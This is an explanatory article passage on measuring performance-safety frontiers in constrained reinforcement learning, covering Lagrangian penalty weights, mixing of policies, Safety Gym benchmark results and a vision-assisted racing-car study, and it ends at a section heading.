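# The Measured Tradeoff Between Task Performance and Safety

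## What a performance-safety frontier is and how one is measured

The tradeoff between task performance and safety is the relation between how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system does its job and how much harm or risk it causes. A warehouse robot's shortest path may pass close to people, so keeping its distance makes it arrive later. A chatbot that refuses every doubtful question to avoid answering dangerous ones is less useful. To measure the relation, researchers run several versions of a system, score each for performance and safety, and plot one score against the other. The best available combinations form the performance-safety frontier, a curve on which neither score can improve without lowering the other. Many papers call it the Pareto frontier, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

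A change to a system can move it along its existing curve on such a plot, as when an operator tells the robot to slow down, or shift the curve itself, as when a better camera lets the robot keep its speed and still avoid people. Published results often give only one point from before the change and one from after, which may not be enough to tell which of the two happened. The theory that helps to tell them apart comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

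### Return, cost and the cost limit

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. If the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy chooses among actions with set probabilities. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects during it. Many papers discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1.

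Safety enters as a second running total. Each step also carries a cost, for instance 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 if it is not. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost limit d and poses this problem, with π standing for the policy:

maximise Return(π) subject to Cost(π) ≤ d

Both quantities are averages over many episodes, so a limit of 25 permits a policy that avoids hazards in three out of four episodes and spends 100 steps inside them in the fourth.

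Solving the problem for every value of the limit d and plotting the best return against d gives the true frontier. The frontier never falls as d grows, because a looser limit only adds options, and it goes flat once the limit allows a policy with the highest return possible without any limit. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that before that point, in problems with finitely many states and actions, every optimal policy within the limit has a cost of exactly d.

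The slope of the frontier at a given point is the extra return for each extra unit of cost allowed, or equivalently the return given up for each unit of cost removed. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use it to measure how restrictive a limit is. Tightening the limit slightly loses a lot of return where the curve is steep and almost none where it is flat. The slope usually varies along the curve, so a statement such as "safety reduces performance by ten per cent" can be true for one stretch of a frontier and badly wrong for the next.

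### The penalty weight

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number. To use them on a constrained problem, researchers fold the cost into the reward with a function known as the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = Return(π) − λ × (Cost(π) − d)

The penalty weight λ is zero or more. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so training amounts to maximising return minus λ times cost. Each unit of cost cancels λ units of return, so at λ = 0.2, five units of cost cancel one unit of return.

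On a smoothly curved frontier, the best policy for a given λ is at the point where the slope equals λ. At lower costs, another unit of cost is worth accepting because it would raise return by more than λ; at higher costs, it would raise return by less. Training one policy for each of many values of λ should therefore yield a series of points along the curve, which is how Spoor and colleagues drew frontiers for a set of simulated robot tasks. This measured frontier shows the combinations of return and cost that one training method reached, and it may lie below the true frontier.

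It is difficult to choose λ in advance so that the trained policy has a particular cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that λ has no straightforward relation to the resulting policy's cost, and that tuning λ can be as hard as the learning problem itself. Many algorithms therefore adjust λ during training, raising it while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below.

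### Why the true frontier cannot bulge inward

Any two policies, one cautious and one bold, can be combined by choosing one at random at the start of each episode. If the bold policy runs with probability p, the average return is p times its return plus (1 − p) times the cautious policy's return, and the average cost follows the same formula. As p goes from 0 to 1, the result moves along the mixing line, the straight line between the two policies' points on the plot.

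If the frontier dipped below the line between the two policies, the coin toss would do better there than the supposedly best policy, which is a contradiction. For average return and average cost, then, the true frontier can be straight or bulge outward, but never inward. As the cost limit is tightened in equal steps, each step therefore reduces the best achievable return by at least as much as the step before.

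In the ordinary case, a single memoryless policy can achieve the same average return and cost as the coin toss, which requires the agent to remember which policy it is running. The proof uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which records the (discounted) share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these shares. The construction, described in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), is to average the occupancy measures of the two policies, then in each state choose each action with a probability equal to its share of the averaged time spent there. The new policy has exactly the averaged occupancy measure, and so the averaged return and cost. Averaging the action probabilities of the two policies would not work in general, because the policies visit the states at different rates.

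The standard treatment of the subject is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). For finite state spaces with known transition probabilities, Altman characterised the set of achievable occupancy measures and reduced the constrained problem to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. According to the blog post, Altman also showed that memoryless policies suffice in constrained problems, but that the best one may have to randomise. An ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, always has an optimal deterministic policy. Altman also extended the theory to infinite state spaces under extra conditions on the costs.

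For any penalty weight λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as large as the best return within the limit, because a policy that respects the limit incurs no net penalty. Each weight therefore gives an upper bound on that return, and the duality gap is the distance between the lowest such bound and the return itself. The gap can be positive in nonconvex problems, and reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is nevertheless zero under three assumptions: rewards and costs are bounded, at least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and the search covers all stochastic policies. Their proof formalizes the mixing argument. They treat the best return as a function of the limit, which is the frontier itself, show by averaging occupancy measures that this function is concave, and apply a standard theorem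 of convex analysis. It follows that varying the weight and varying the limit trace the same frontier.

### A worked example with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. Route A has return 10 and cost 0, route B has return 20 and cost 50, and route C has return 14 and cost 30. If the average cost can be at most 30, the robot does best by mixing A and B. Taking B on 60% of trips and A on the other 40% gives an average cost of 30 and an average return of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. Always taking C, the best single route within the limit, has the same cost but a return of only 14. The frontier is the straight line from A to B, with a slope of 10/50 = 0.2, and C lies below it.

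A researcher who did not know this might sweep the penalty weight. The table gives return minus λ times cost for each route.

| Penalty weight λ | Route A | Route B | Route C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 14 | B |
| 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 11 | B |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | A and B tie |
| 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | A |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 2 | A |

Route C never scores highest, because it beats B only when λ is above 0.3 and beats A only when λ is below about 0.13. The sweep therefore jumps from B to A at λ = 0.2, and the measured cost drops from 50 to 0. Plotted against the penalty weight, the results form a cliff, as if a tiny increase in caution had halved the robot's performance. Plotted against cost, the same results are the two ends of a straight line, along which each unit of safety gives up the same amount of performance. A cliff in a graph plotted against a training setting may therefore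 reflect only that setting.

The theorem also holds in the example. With d = 30, the upper bound from the Lagrangian is 20 at λ = 0, 18 at λ = 0.1, 16 at λ = 0.2 and 19 at λ = 0.3. The lowest bound, 16, equals the return of the mixture, so the gap is zero. If the robot had to commit to one route, the best return within the limit would be 14, from C, and the gap would be 2.

Knowing the right weight is not enough to find the right policy. At λ = 0.2, A, B and every mixture of them have the same score, so the score cannot single out the 60/40 split. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) presents a small problem in which every fixed weight fails this way. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the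 two available moves solves the problem. But this policy gets the highest score only when the weights make all three places equally rewarding, and then every policy gets that score, including one that never leaves the first region.

They fix this by continuing to adjust the weight while the agent is in use. In the three-route example, suppose that after every trip λ changes by 0.001 times the trip's cost minus the limit. A trip on B exceeds the limit by 20 and raises λ by 0.02, while a trip on A falls 30 below the limit and lowers λ by 0.03. Around λ = 0.2 the robot switches back and forth between the two routes, and the changes in λ cancel out when it takes B three times for every two trips on A, which is the 60/40 mixture. The long-run average is right, although no single policy along the way is. An experimenter who stops training at an arbitrary moment and tests the last policy will record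 either A or B, and so may report that the robot violates the limit or that its policy is more cautious than necessary.

### Where the guarantee breaks

The mixing argument works only if randomising is allowed, which it may not be. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give the example of a patient's treatment, where a coin toss may be inappropriate. The 2020 blog post adds that choosing at random what a customer or passenger gets reduces accountability. It also shows that the best deterministic policy can fall short of the best stochastic one by as much as the whole distance between the best and worst policies, and that checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. A fixed timetable can sometimes replace randomising. For example,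 three trips on B followed by two on A give the same averages as the weighted coin.

Without mixing, route C is a reasonable choice because neither A nor B beats it on both scores, and the frontier of single routes bulges inward. No weighted sum of return and cost can find such a point, whatever the weights. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) called this a fundamental limitation of the technique in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, and provided three test problems with known frontiers that demonstrate it. According to Roijers and colleagues, the policies that weighted sums can find are enough if the user's preferences are themselves a weighted sum, or if random mixtures are acceptable, because mixtures of those policies fill in the rest of the frontier. The full set of unbeaten policies is needed only when the user wants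 to choose among deterministic policies and has preferences that no weighted sum captures.

This condition explains an apparent disagreement in recent work. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the weighted sum, arguing that the achievable set is convex for stationary policies, whereas *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tests, rejects it as ineffective on non-convex frontiers. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested weighted methods on a game in which a submarine seeks treasure. Richer treasure is farther away and every step carries a penalty, so the frontier bulges inward. They trained with eleven evenly spaced pairs of weights and also ran a second, larger task. The methods' performance depended heavily on the environment and the shape of the frontier, and they favoured some regions of the frontier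 over others.

Chebyshev scalarisation, an alternative, scores each policy by its worst shortfall from an ideal point. For the three routes, the ideal is return 20 at cost 0. If a unit of missing return counts five times as much as a unit of cost, the worst shortfall is 50 for A, 50 for B and 30 for C, so C now wins. *GraphAllocBench* found a smoothed version of this score the most robust of the scores it tested on frontiers that bulge strongly inward.

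Worst-case limits also break the guarantee. If no single trip may cost more than 30, the 60/40 mixture violates the limit on three trips out of five, and C is the best route allowed. Designers who are unsure how the environment behaves may want a different kind of worst-case limit, one that holds under every model in some range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example with a duality gap above zero, which closes exactly when the range shrinks to a single model. A likely reason is that the method for turning a coin toss into one memoryless policy depends on the transition probabilities, so a policy that reproduces the mixture under one model does not reproduce it under another.

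The most common problem in practice is imperfect training. The theorems concern the best possible policy, which a learning algorithm may never find. Paternain and colleagues showed that for a neural network able to imitate any policy to within an error ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ); with γ = 0.99, that multiplies the error by 100. They acknowledged that most networks in use are less flexible, since they output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal by a safe bridge and avoid a shorter, unsafe one. When an exact path-finding method solved each penalised problem, the gap vanished. When a single approximate learning step replaced this method, the gap shrank more slowly and could be expected only to settle near zero. With a very coarse description of the grid, the agent could not learn a successful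 policy.

A measured frontier has a dent where a policy falls below the line between two others by more than the measurement noise. Choosing at random between those two policies would have done better on average. If averages are the right measure and mixing policies is acceptable, the dent is a shortcoming of the training and isn't evidence that safety requires giving up an unusual amount of performance at that point.

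### Movement along a curve and a shift of the curve

For language models, the two scores are helpfulness, which is how well a model does what the user asks, and harmlessness, which is how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. Over-refusal is declining a request that is in fact harmless, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer program. When the scores are averages over many requests, the mixing argument also applies, because an operator could send each request at random to one of two models and obtain any point on the line between their scores.

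The cleanest way to measure the tradeoff is to compare one system at several settings. The experimenter changes the penalty weight, the cost limit or the threshold at which a filter refuses, and keeps everything else the same. The points then lie on one curve, and the slope between them measures how much performance the system's operator gives up for a given gain in safety.

Comparisons are harder to interpret when several training recipes are applied to one base model, because each recipe has its own curve. Suppose that engineers retrain the delivery robot and the new version averages a return of 12 at a cost of 10. The old robot could already do that by taking A on four trips out of five and B on the fifth, so the retraining has only moved it along the old frontier. A return of 15 at the same cost would be 3 above the mixing line and would count as a shift of the frontier. A return of 11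 would be safer than B but still worse than randomly mixing A and B. However, the mixing line is only a lower bound on what the old system could do. Where the old frontier lies above that line between measured points, a new recipe can beat the line just by finding a policy that the old training missed. To rule that out, the experimenter has to sweep the old recipe's settings as carefully as the new one's.

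Models differ in size, data and many other ways besides safety training, so a line through their scores may not show a tradeoff that any of them faces. For example, model X might reach a return of 10 at cost 0 or 20 at cost 50, while the stronger model Y reaches 15 at cost 0 or 25 at cost 50. In both models, lowering cost by one unit lowers return by 0.2. But if X's developer publishes only its cost-50 result and Y's developer only its cost-0 result, the line through those two points has a slope of 0.1. If each publishes only the other result, the slope is 0.3.

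## Eight simulated robot tasks and their measured frontiers

Spoor and colleagues measured frontiers for eight simulated robot tasks. The tasks come from a suite that researchers in safe reinforcement learning have used, in various versions, as a common benchmark since 2019.

### What the robots do and what counts as cost

Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI introduced the first version, Safety Gym, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Its three robots are Point, which turns and moves on a flat floor; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target, in a layout that changes at random every episode. It should avoid hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, every step with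 an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Ray and colleagues compared algorithms that ignored cost with algorithms that had to keep it below 25 per episode, or 2.5% of the steps. Their baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. Adding a penalty weight that adjusts itself during training removed about 97% of PPO's cost above the limit but reduced its return to 24% of the original, averaged over 18 tasks. Under the same limit, PPO kept 35% of its return in the nine tasks with fewer unsafe objects and 13% in the nine with more.

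Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite and added robots and tasks. In their velocity tasks, a robot must run as fast as possible, and each step above a speed threshold has a cost of 1. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the threshold is half the top speed the robot reaches after a million steps of ordinary PPO training. Across six velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO with a penalty had 98% less cost and 45% less return than ordinary PPO. These figures describe only two points, so they give the average slope between them but not the shape of the curve.

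Spoor and colleagues chose eight tasks, four of which use the Point robot. In PointGoal, it drives to one goal after another among eight hazards, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page. In PointButton, it must press whichever of four buttons is lit, and cost comes from wrong buttons, four gremlins and four hazards, according to the *Button* page. In PointPush, it pushes a box to a target while avoiding hazards. PointCircle rewards fast laps around a circle and adds cost when the robot goes outside either of two walls. Its episodes last only 500 steps, according to the *Circle* page. The other four are velocity tasks for the two-dimensional, one-legged Hopper and three robots with more legs, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant.

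### The sweep and its three shapes

Spoor and colleagues released their study in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They trained PPO at 25 fixed penalty weights from 0.1 to 10, each about a fifth larger than the one before. For each task and weight, they trained ten policies that differed only in their random seed, which determines the chance events in a run. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and they recorded its average return and cost over the last 5% of steps. This sweep took 2,000 runs. They used another 480 runs to compare three ways of setting the weight, at two cost limits per task.

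Spoor and colleagues used a rescaling proposed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), which gives return and cost equal influence on each policy update when the weight λ is 1. A given λ therefore means roughly the same thing in a task with returns of 20 and a task with returns of 4,000. However, the scaling factor changes during training, so a run at a fixed λ does not maximise one fixed combination of return and cost. With this rescaling, λ also no longer equals the slope of the frontier, so the slope has to be calculated from the measured returns and costs.

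The PointCircle curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so a designer can reduce cost to about 20 with little loss of return. The PointButton curve is close to a straight line. The Hopper curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

For each task, Spoor and colleagues also used the sweep to pick a fixed weight for each of two cost limits. The limits were 10 and 25 in the navigation tasks and 25 and 400 in the velocity tasks. The table shows the results of policies trained at those weights, the slope between the two results, and the cost limits Spoor and colleagues recommend for future tests.

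| Task | Tighter limit | Looser limit | Slope | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | return 43.4, cost 3.9 | return 45.2, cost 4.8 | unreliable | 20; 150 |
| PointGoal | return 5.8, cost 8.5 | return 23.8, cost 25.5 | 1.06 | 15; 40 |
| PointButton | return 0.3, cost 11.4 | return 3.8, cost 14.1 | 1.29 | 50; 150 |
| PointPush | return 0.9, cost 11.9 | return 5.0, cost 28.1 | 0.25 | 10; 50 |
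| Hopper | return 1,292, cost 6 | return 1,980, cost 429 | 1.6 | 5; 200; 400 |
| Walker2d | return 2,669, cost 3 | return 4,334, cost 410 | 4.1 | 5; 400 |
| HalfCheetah | return 2,862, cost 5 | return 4,089, cost 284 | 4.4 | 5; 400 |
| Ant | return −2,602, cost 1 | return 4,023, cost 506 | 13.1 | 5; 400 |

### Slopes from achieved costs

The slopes in the table use the costs that the policies achieved, which often differ from the limits. For PointGoal this makes little difference. Return rises by 18.0 and achieved cost by 17.0, a slope of 1.06, whereas dividing by the 15 units between the limits would give 1.2. For PointCircle, the results at limits of 10 and 25 cannot show whether the frontier is flat, because the achieved cost rose by less than 1 between them. The weight chosen for the limit of 25 produced policies with a cost of 4.8. Dividing the 1.7 rise in return by the difference between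 the limits would give a slope of 0.12 and make the frontier look flat.

In other runs on PointCircle, policies trained with an automatically adjusted weight earned a return of 46.1 at a cost of 23.4, barely more than the 45.2 at a cost of 4.8. Most of the steep part of the frontier therefore seems to lie at costs of only a few units. Cost probably also changes abruptly as λ passes some value slightly below 0.8, the weight chosen for the limit of 25. Smoothing would spread such a jump over neighbouring weights and make the wrong weight appear correct for the limit.

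The PointGoal frontier has a clear bend. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* page, which reports benchmark results for a widely used software library, gives ordinary PPO a return of 25.4 at a cost of 55.7. Reducing cost from there to 25.5, the level of the fixed-weight policies, lowers return by less than 2, a slope of about 0.05. Reducing it by another 17 lowers return by 18, a slope about twenty times as steep. The comparison is rough because OmniSafe trained for only 10 million steps, but small errors would not hide a difference that large.

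Even so, safety may not require the whole fall in return from 23.8 to 5.8. A robot that never moves gets no return and, unless it starts inside a hazard, no cost. Running the policy that earned 23.8 in one episode out of three and standing still in the other two would give an average cost of 8.5 and a return of 7.9, which is higher than 5.8. The ten runs vary enough that chance could explain the gap, but if the gap is real, PPO trained under a heavy penalty did worse than this mix.

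On PointButton, the fixed-weight results differ by only 2.7 units of cost, which is too little to estimate a reliable slope. Runs with an automatically adjusted weight cover more of the curve. Their return rises from 0.5 at a cost of 7.8 to 5.6 at a cost of 26.7, a slope of 0.27. The slope is 0.17 between that last point and ordinary PPO in OmniSafe's results, which has a return of 27.0 at a cost of 152. The curve is close to a straight line compared with PointGoal's, where the slope changes twentyfold.

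Spoor and colleagues conclude that the velocity tasks have more restrictive constraints because their slopes are larger, though they note that the scales of return and cost differ. Those scales account for most of the contrast. On PointGoal, each additional unit of cost between the two table entries comes with an increase in return of about 4% of ordinary PPO's return. On Walker2d, the increase is less than 0.1%, and even over the lowest part of the curve, between costs of 3 and 23, it is about 0.4%. Comparing slopes between tasks therefore requires a common unit, although slopes along one task's curve can be compared directly.

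### Why Hopper's curve should not steepen again

A true frontier for average return and average cost cannot become steeper as cost rises, because choosing at random between two policies for each episode can achieve any weighted average of their results. Hopper's measured frontier becomes steeper at a cost of about 300, so part of the flatter stretch before that point is lower than such a mix could reach.

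At a cost of 358, the dent in Hopper's frontier is an estimated 245 points of return deep. Policies trained with an automatically adjusted weight and a limit of 25 returned 1,683 at a cost of 24.5, while those trained with a fixed weight chosen for a limit of 400 returned 1,980 at a cost of 429. Using the higher-cost policies in 82% of episodes and the lower-cost ones in the rest would give an average cost of 358 and a return of about 1,927. The policies that Spoor and colleagues trained directly for a limit of 400, with automatic adjustment, also had a cost of 358 but returned only 1,683, no more than the policies trained for a limit of 25.

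Chance may account for that. Across the ten fixed-weight runs for the limit of 400, return had a standard deviation of 623, so the estimated gap of 245 has a typical random error of roughly 170. Spoor and colleagues attribute a related oddity, a small range of weights in which Hopper's return rises as the penalty grows, to smoothing across highly variable runs. A few runs in which the robot never learns to hop properly would lower the average at the weights where they occurred, and smoothing would turn these scattered failures into a continuous dip. If smoothing treats return and cost alike, it can place the estimate below the true frontier but, apart from sampling noise, not above it, because an average over seeds or neighbouring weights is a mixture of policies.

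The evidence of imperfect training is better at the low-cost end of the curve. The fixed-weight policies in the table returned 1,292 at a cost of 6.3, with a standard deviation of 604, which suggests that some of them hopped well and others hardly at all. OmniSafe lists several algorithms that did better on the same task within 10 million steps. One returned 1,716 at a cost of 7.5, and a version of PPO that ends an episode early once the robot has been unsafe returned 1,643 at a cost of 0.8. So a hopper can be almost perfectly safe and still return about as much as in the flat stretch. The steep rise up to a cost of 25 therefore comes largely from how PPO trained under a fixed weight.

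The definition of cost suggests that the true frontier starts high at zero cost and rises gently, in something close to a straight line. A robot that always stays just below the speed threshold has no cost. Each step above the threshold adds 1 to the cost, however fast the robot is going, so the best use of a cost allowance is to run at full speed for part of the time.

On Ant, raising the limit from 25 to 400 with one form of automatic adjustment lowered the return from 3,387 to 2,727, which cannot happen on a true frontier. Ant's return of −2,602 in the table, with a standard deviation of 6,697, must come from a few runs that failed badly, and it inflates the slope of 13.1.

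### Automatic updates of the penalty weight

Most researchers do not sweep the weight but let the algorithm adjust it during training, in the simplest case by gradient ascent:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (cost − limit))

The step size η, which Spoor and colleagues set to 0.035, determines how fast λ reacts.

Stooke and colleagues explained why this rule tends to oscillate. λ rises for as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost comes back down to the limit. The penalty is then too strong, and the policy becomes overcautious. λ now falls until cost climbs back to the limit, when the penalty is too weak. In control engineering, a rule that responds only to accumulated error is called integral control, and oscillation is a known weakness of it.

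Their remedy was the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which is standard in industrial machinery:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The excess is the cost minus the limit. The proportional term responds to a violation at once and disappears when the violation ends. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost before it reaches the limit, and the integral term removes any violation that persists. When the four-legged Doggo robot pressed buttons under limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, adding a proportional term damped the oscillations. A much faster integral term also removed them, but λ then swung between extremes and return fell.

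Stooke and colleagues report that proportional control expanded the frontier, but the horizontal axis of their plot is the total violation over all of training. The result is an improvement for a robot that learns in the physical world, where accidents during training matter. It does not show that the finished policies offer better combinations of return and cost.

In the comparison by Spoor and colleagues, no method was best in every case. The winner here is the method with the highest return among those that met the limit on average. Gradient ascent won seven of the sixteen combinations of task and limit, PID won six, and the fixed weight won two. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, none of the three methods met the limit, and two of them exceeded it by about half a unit on average. The winner also changed with the limit. Gradient ascent won three of the four navigation tasks at a limit of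 10, and PID won three at a limit of 25.

Spoor and colleagues attribute such reversals to the differing slopes of the frontiers. The PID settings offer another explanation. K_P and K_I were both 0.0001 and K_D was zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues had tested proportional terms of 0.25 and 1. At 0.0001, a cost 100 above the limit adds only 0.01 to λ through the proportional term, so λ depends almost entirely on the integral term, which accumulates slowly. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, the fixed weight was 4.67. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run contains 1,750 updates, and a constant excess of 17 would raise λ by only about 3. The PID runs ended with an average cost of 27.5, probably because λ was still too low. Their return of 22.3 was well above the 6.6 of gradient ascent, but only because they had stopped at a different point on the curve. The other methods reached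 a similar return at a limit of 25.

Other comparisons are also mixed. Ji and colleagues found that PID control reduced the share of training spent far above the limit, while *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary update, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more general controller in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. It includes both rules as special cases, and they report up to 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average cost. The lower cost could still reflect movement along the same tradeoff curve, and ruling that out requires comparing returns at equal cost.

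### What a single limit of 25 can hide

The limit of 25 began as a setting in the 2019 experiments. Ray and colleagues left it out of Safety Gym itself because they thought the system's designer should decide how much cost is acceptable, but it has become a convention. Ji and colleagues express their costs as multiples of 25, all of OmniSafe's published results use the limit, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to every environment.

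The same limit is stricter on some tasks than on others. It allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5% of the steps of a PointGoal episode but in 5% of a PointCircle episode, which is half as long. On PointGoal it falls near the bend in the frontier, where well-trained policies keep over 90% of the return of ordinary PPO. On PointButton they keep about a fifth. Spoor and colleagues recommend much higher limits for PointButton, 50 and 150. They chose their recommended limits so that each task has at least one on a steep stretch of the frontier and one on a flatter stretch.

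A limit that is too tight for a task can make all methods look alike. When *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a limit of 20 to every task, four methods had returns near zero on the button and box-pushing tasks, although three of them had returns above 23 on the goal task. Choosing a separate limit for each task avoids this problem but lets researchers pick the limit that favors their method. In its velocity tests, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) selected its method's best limit after training, while the competing methods had trained with a limit of 25.

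The same study retrained one of the competitors, PPOSaute, at a cost limit of 5 to check whether a tighter limit would have helped them too. Cost fell in all 22 environments, and return mostly stayed the same or fell. On Ant, cost dropped from 17.5 to 3.9 while return went from 2,711 to 2,704, so the measured frontier is nearly flat between these two points. PPOSaute did not meet the limit of 5 in any of the 16 navigation tasks.

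A similar pattern appears in *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano. It tests two algorithms under four limits on the motors' power use (4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144). One algorithm played less accurately at the two strictest limits, while the other was least accurate at the loosest. The second result again cannot reflect the frontier itself, because the best achievable accuracy cannot fall as the limit loosens. Noise and incomplete training are both likely causes, since each limit was tested with three seeds and 5 million training steps.

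The measured frontier also depends on the training algorithm. In a preliminary test, Spoor and colleagues repeated the PointCircle sweep with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy, whereas PPO learns only from fresh experience. With 15 weights and five seeds, SAC produced worse combinations of performance and safety than PPO did. Both sweeps used the same robot, walls and reward, so the true frontier was the same, and the gap between the two curves measures how far SAC's training fell short of PPO's.

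Results at a cost limit of 25 may depend as much on the amount of training as on the safety constraint. On PointGoal, OmniSafe's version of PPO with a gradient-ascent penalty returned 13.0 at a cost of 25.8 after 10 million steps. Spoor and colleagues used the same basic method for 35 million steps and got 22.8 at a cost of 25.5. Ordinary PPO returned 25.4, so the loss of return fell from about half to about a tenth at nearly the same cost. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, such as the rescaling of the cost term, but *Stochastic Decision Horizons* likewise reports much better PointGoal results for two other algorithms with longer training.

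## How better perception and planning move the frontier in robot tasks

A measured tradeoff may come from the task or from the agent's limits. If the only fast route runs through a crowd, every robot has to choose between speed and safety, but a robot that detects people late has to go slower than one that detects them early to be equally safe. The environment, the robot's body and its sensors determine the true frontier, so a better sensor can shift it. Better training or planning with the same sensors can only bring the measured frontier closer to the true one.

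Suppose route B has a cost of 50 because the delivery robot's range finder detects people at the last moment, and a camera cuts this cost to 10. Under a cost limit of 10, the robot can now take B every time, which raises the best average return from 12 to 20 and shifts the true frontier. Now suppose the robot has no camera and found only routes A and C during training. At a cost limit of 30, the measured return is 14, and a planner that finds B raises it to 16. A return of 16 was already possible before the planner found B, so only the measured frontier has moved.

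### A racing car with a vision model

In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether a vision model could make a simulated racing car safer. They used FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which each step the car spends touching a barrier or cone has a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 40 simulated seconds. The car receives 64 numbers, including its position, speed and range readings. The easiest level has a clear track, and the hardest has eight barricades inside the racing line.

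Ordinary Lagrangian training reacts late, they argue, because the penalty weight λ rises only after the car has hit things too often. They therefore added CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and kept it frozen, meaning that training did not change it. At each step CLIP compares the view from the car with four descriptions of good driving and four of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Each set of descriptions yields a score between 0 and 1. The reward grows by 0.1 times the good-driving score, and the danger score enters the update of the penalty weight:

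new λ = max(0, old λ + η₁ × (cost − limit) + η₂ × (danger − 0.5))

The step sizes are η₁ = 0.035 and η₂ = 0.01, and "danger" is the average score over a batch of driving. The full method also multiplies CLIP's scores by a confidence factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 0 when the balance between the two scores is typical for the track, and larger when it is unusual.

The table gives results at the hardest level after a million training steps. The limit was 25 unless the table gives another.

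| Agent | Seeds | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit, no vision | 3 | 1.3 | 269.2 |
| PPO with penalty, no vision | 3 | 0.7 | 55.8 |
| Vision bonus, limit 15 | 1 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| Vision bonus, limit 25 | 3 | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| Vision bonus, limit 35 | 1 | 63.9 | 46.5 |
| Vision bonus and danger term | 3 | 63.8 | 40.2 |
| Vision bonus, danger term and confidence factor | 5 | 31.8 | 22.5 |
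| Vision bonus and danger term, η₁ doubled | 3 | 63.9 | 20.1 |

The runs at limits of 15, 25 and 35 were meant to trace the curve of an agent that has the vision bonus but no danger term. The agent's cost barely changed with the limit, so tightening the limit from 35 to 15 widened the violation from 11.5 to 27.5, while return stayed the same. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that this agent has no usable frontier in that range and that the full method, at a cost of 22.5, lies off the agent's curve. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the full method as a cautious operating point and "not a Pareto improvement".

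The test provides limited evidence because the limits of 15 and 35 were each run with only one seed. With that same seed, the costs at limits of 15, 25 and 35 were 42.5, 47.5 and 46.5, which looks like noise around a constant. A frontier cannot explain a roughly constant cost that exceeds all three limits. The penalty weight keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so either training ended before the penalty was strong enough or the agent had not learned which actions avoid collisions.

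### What the racing returns measure

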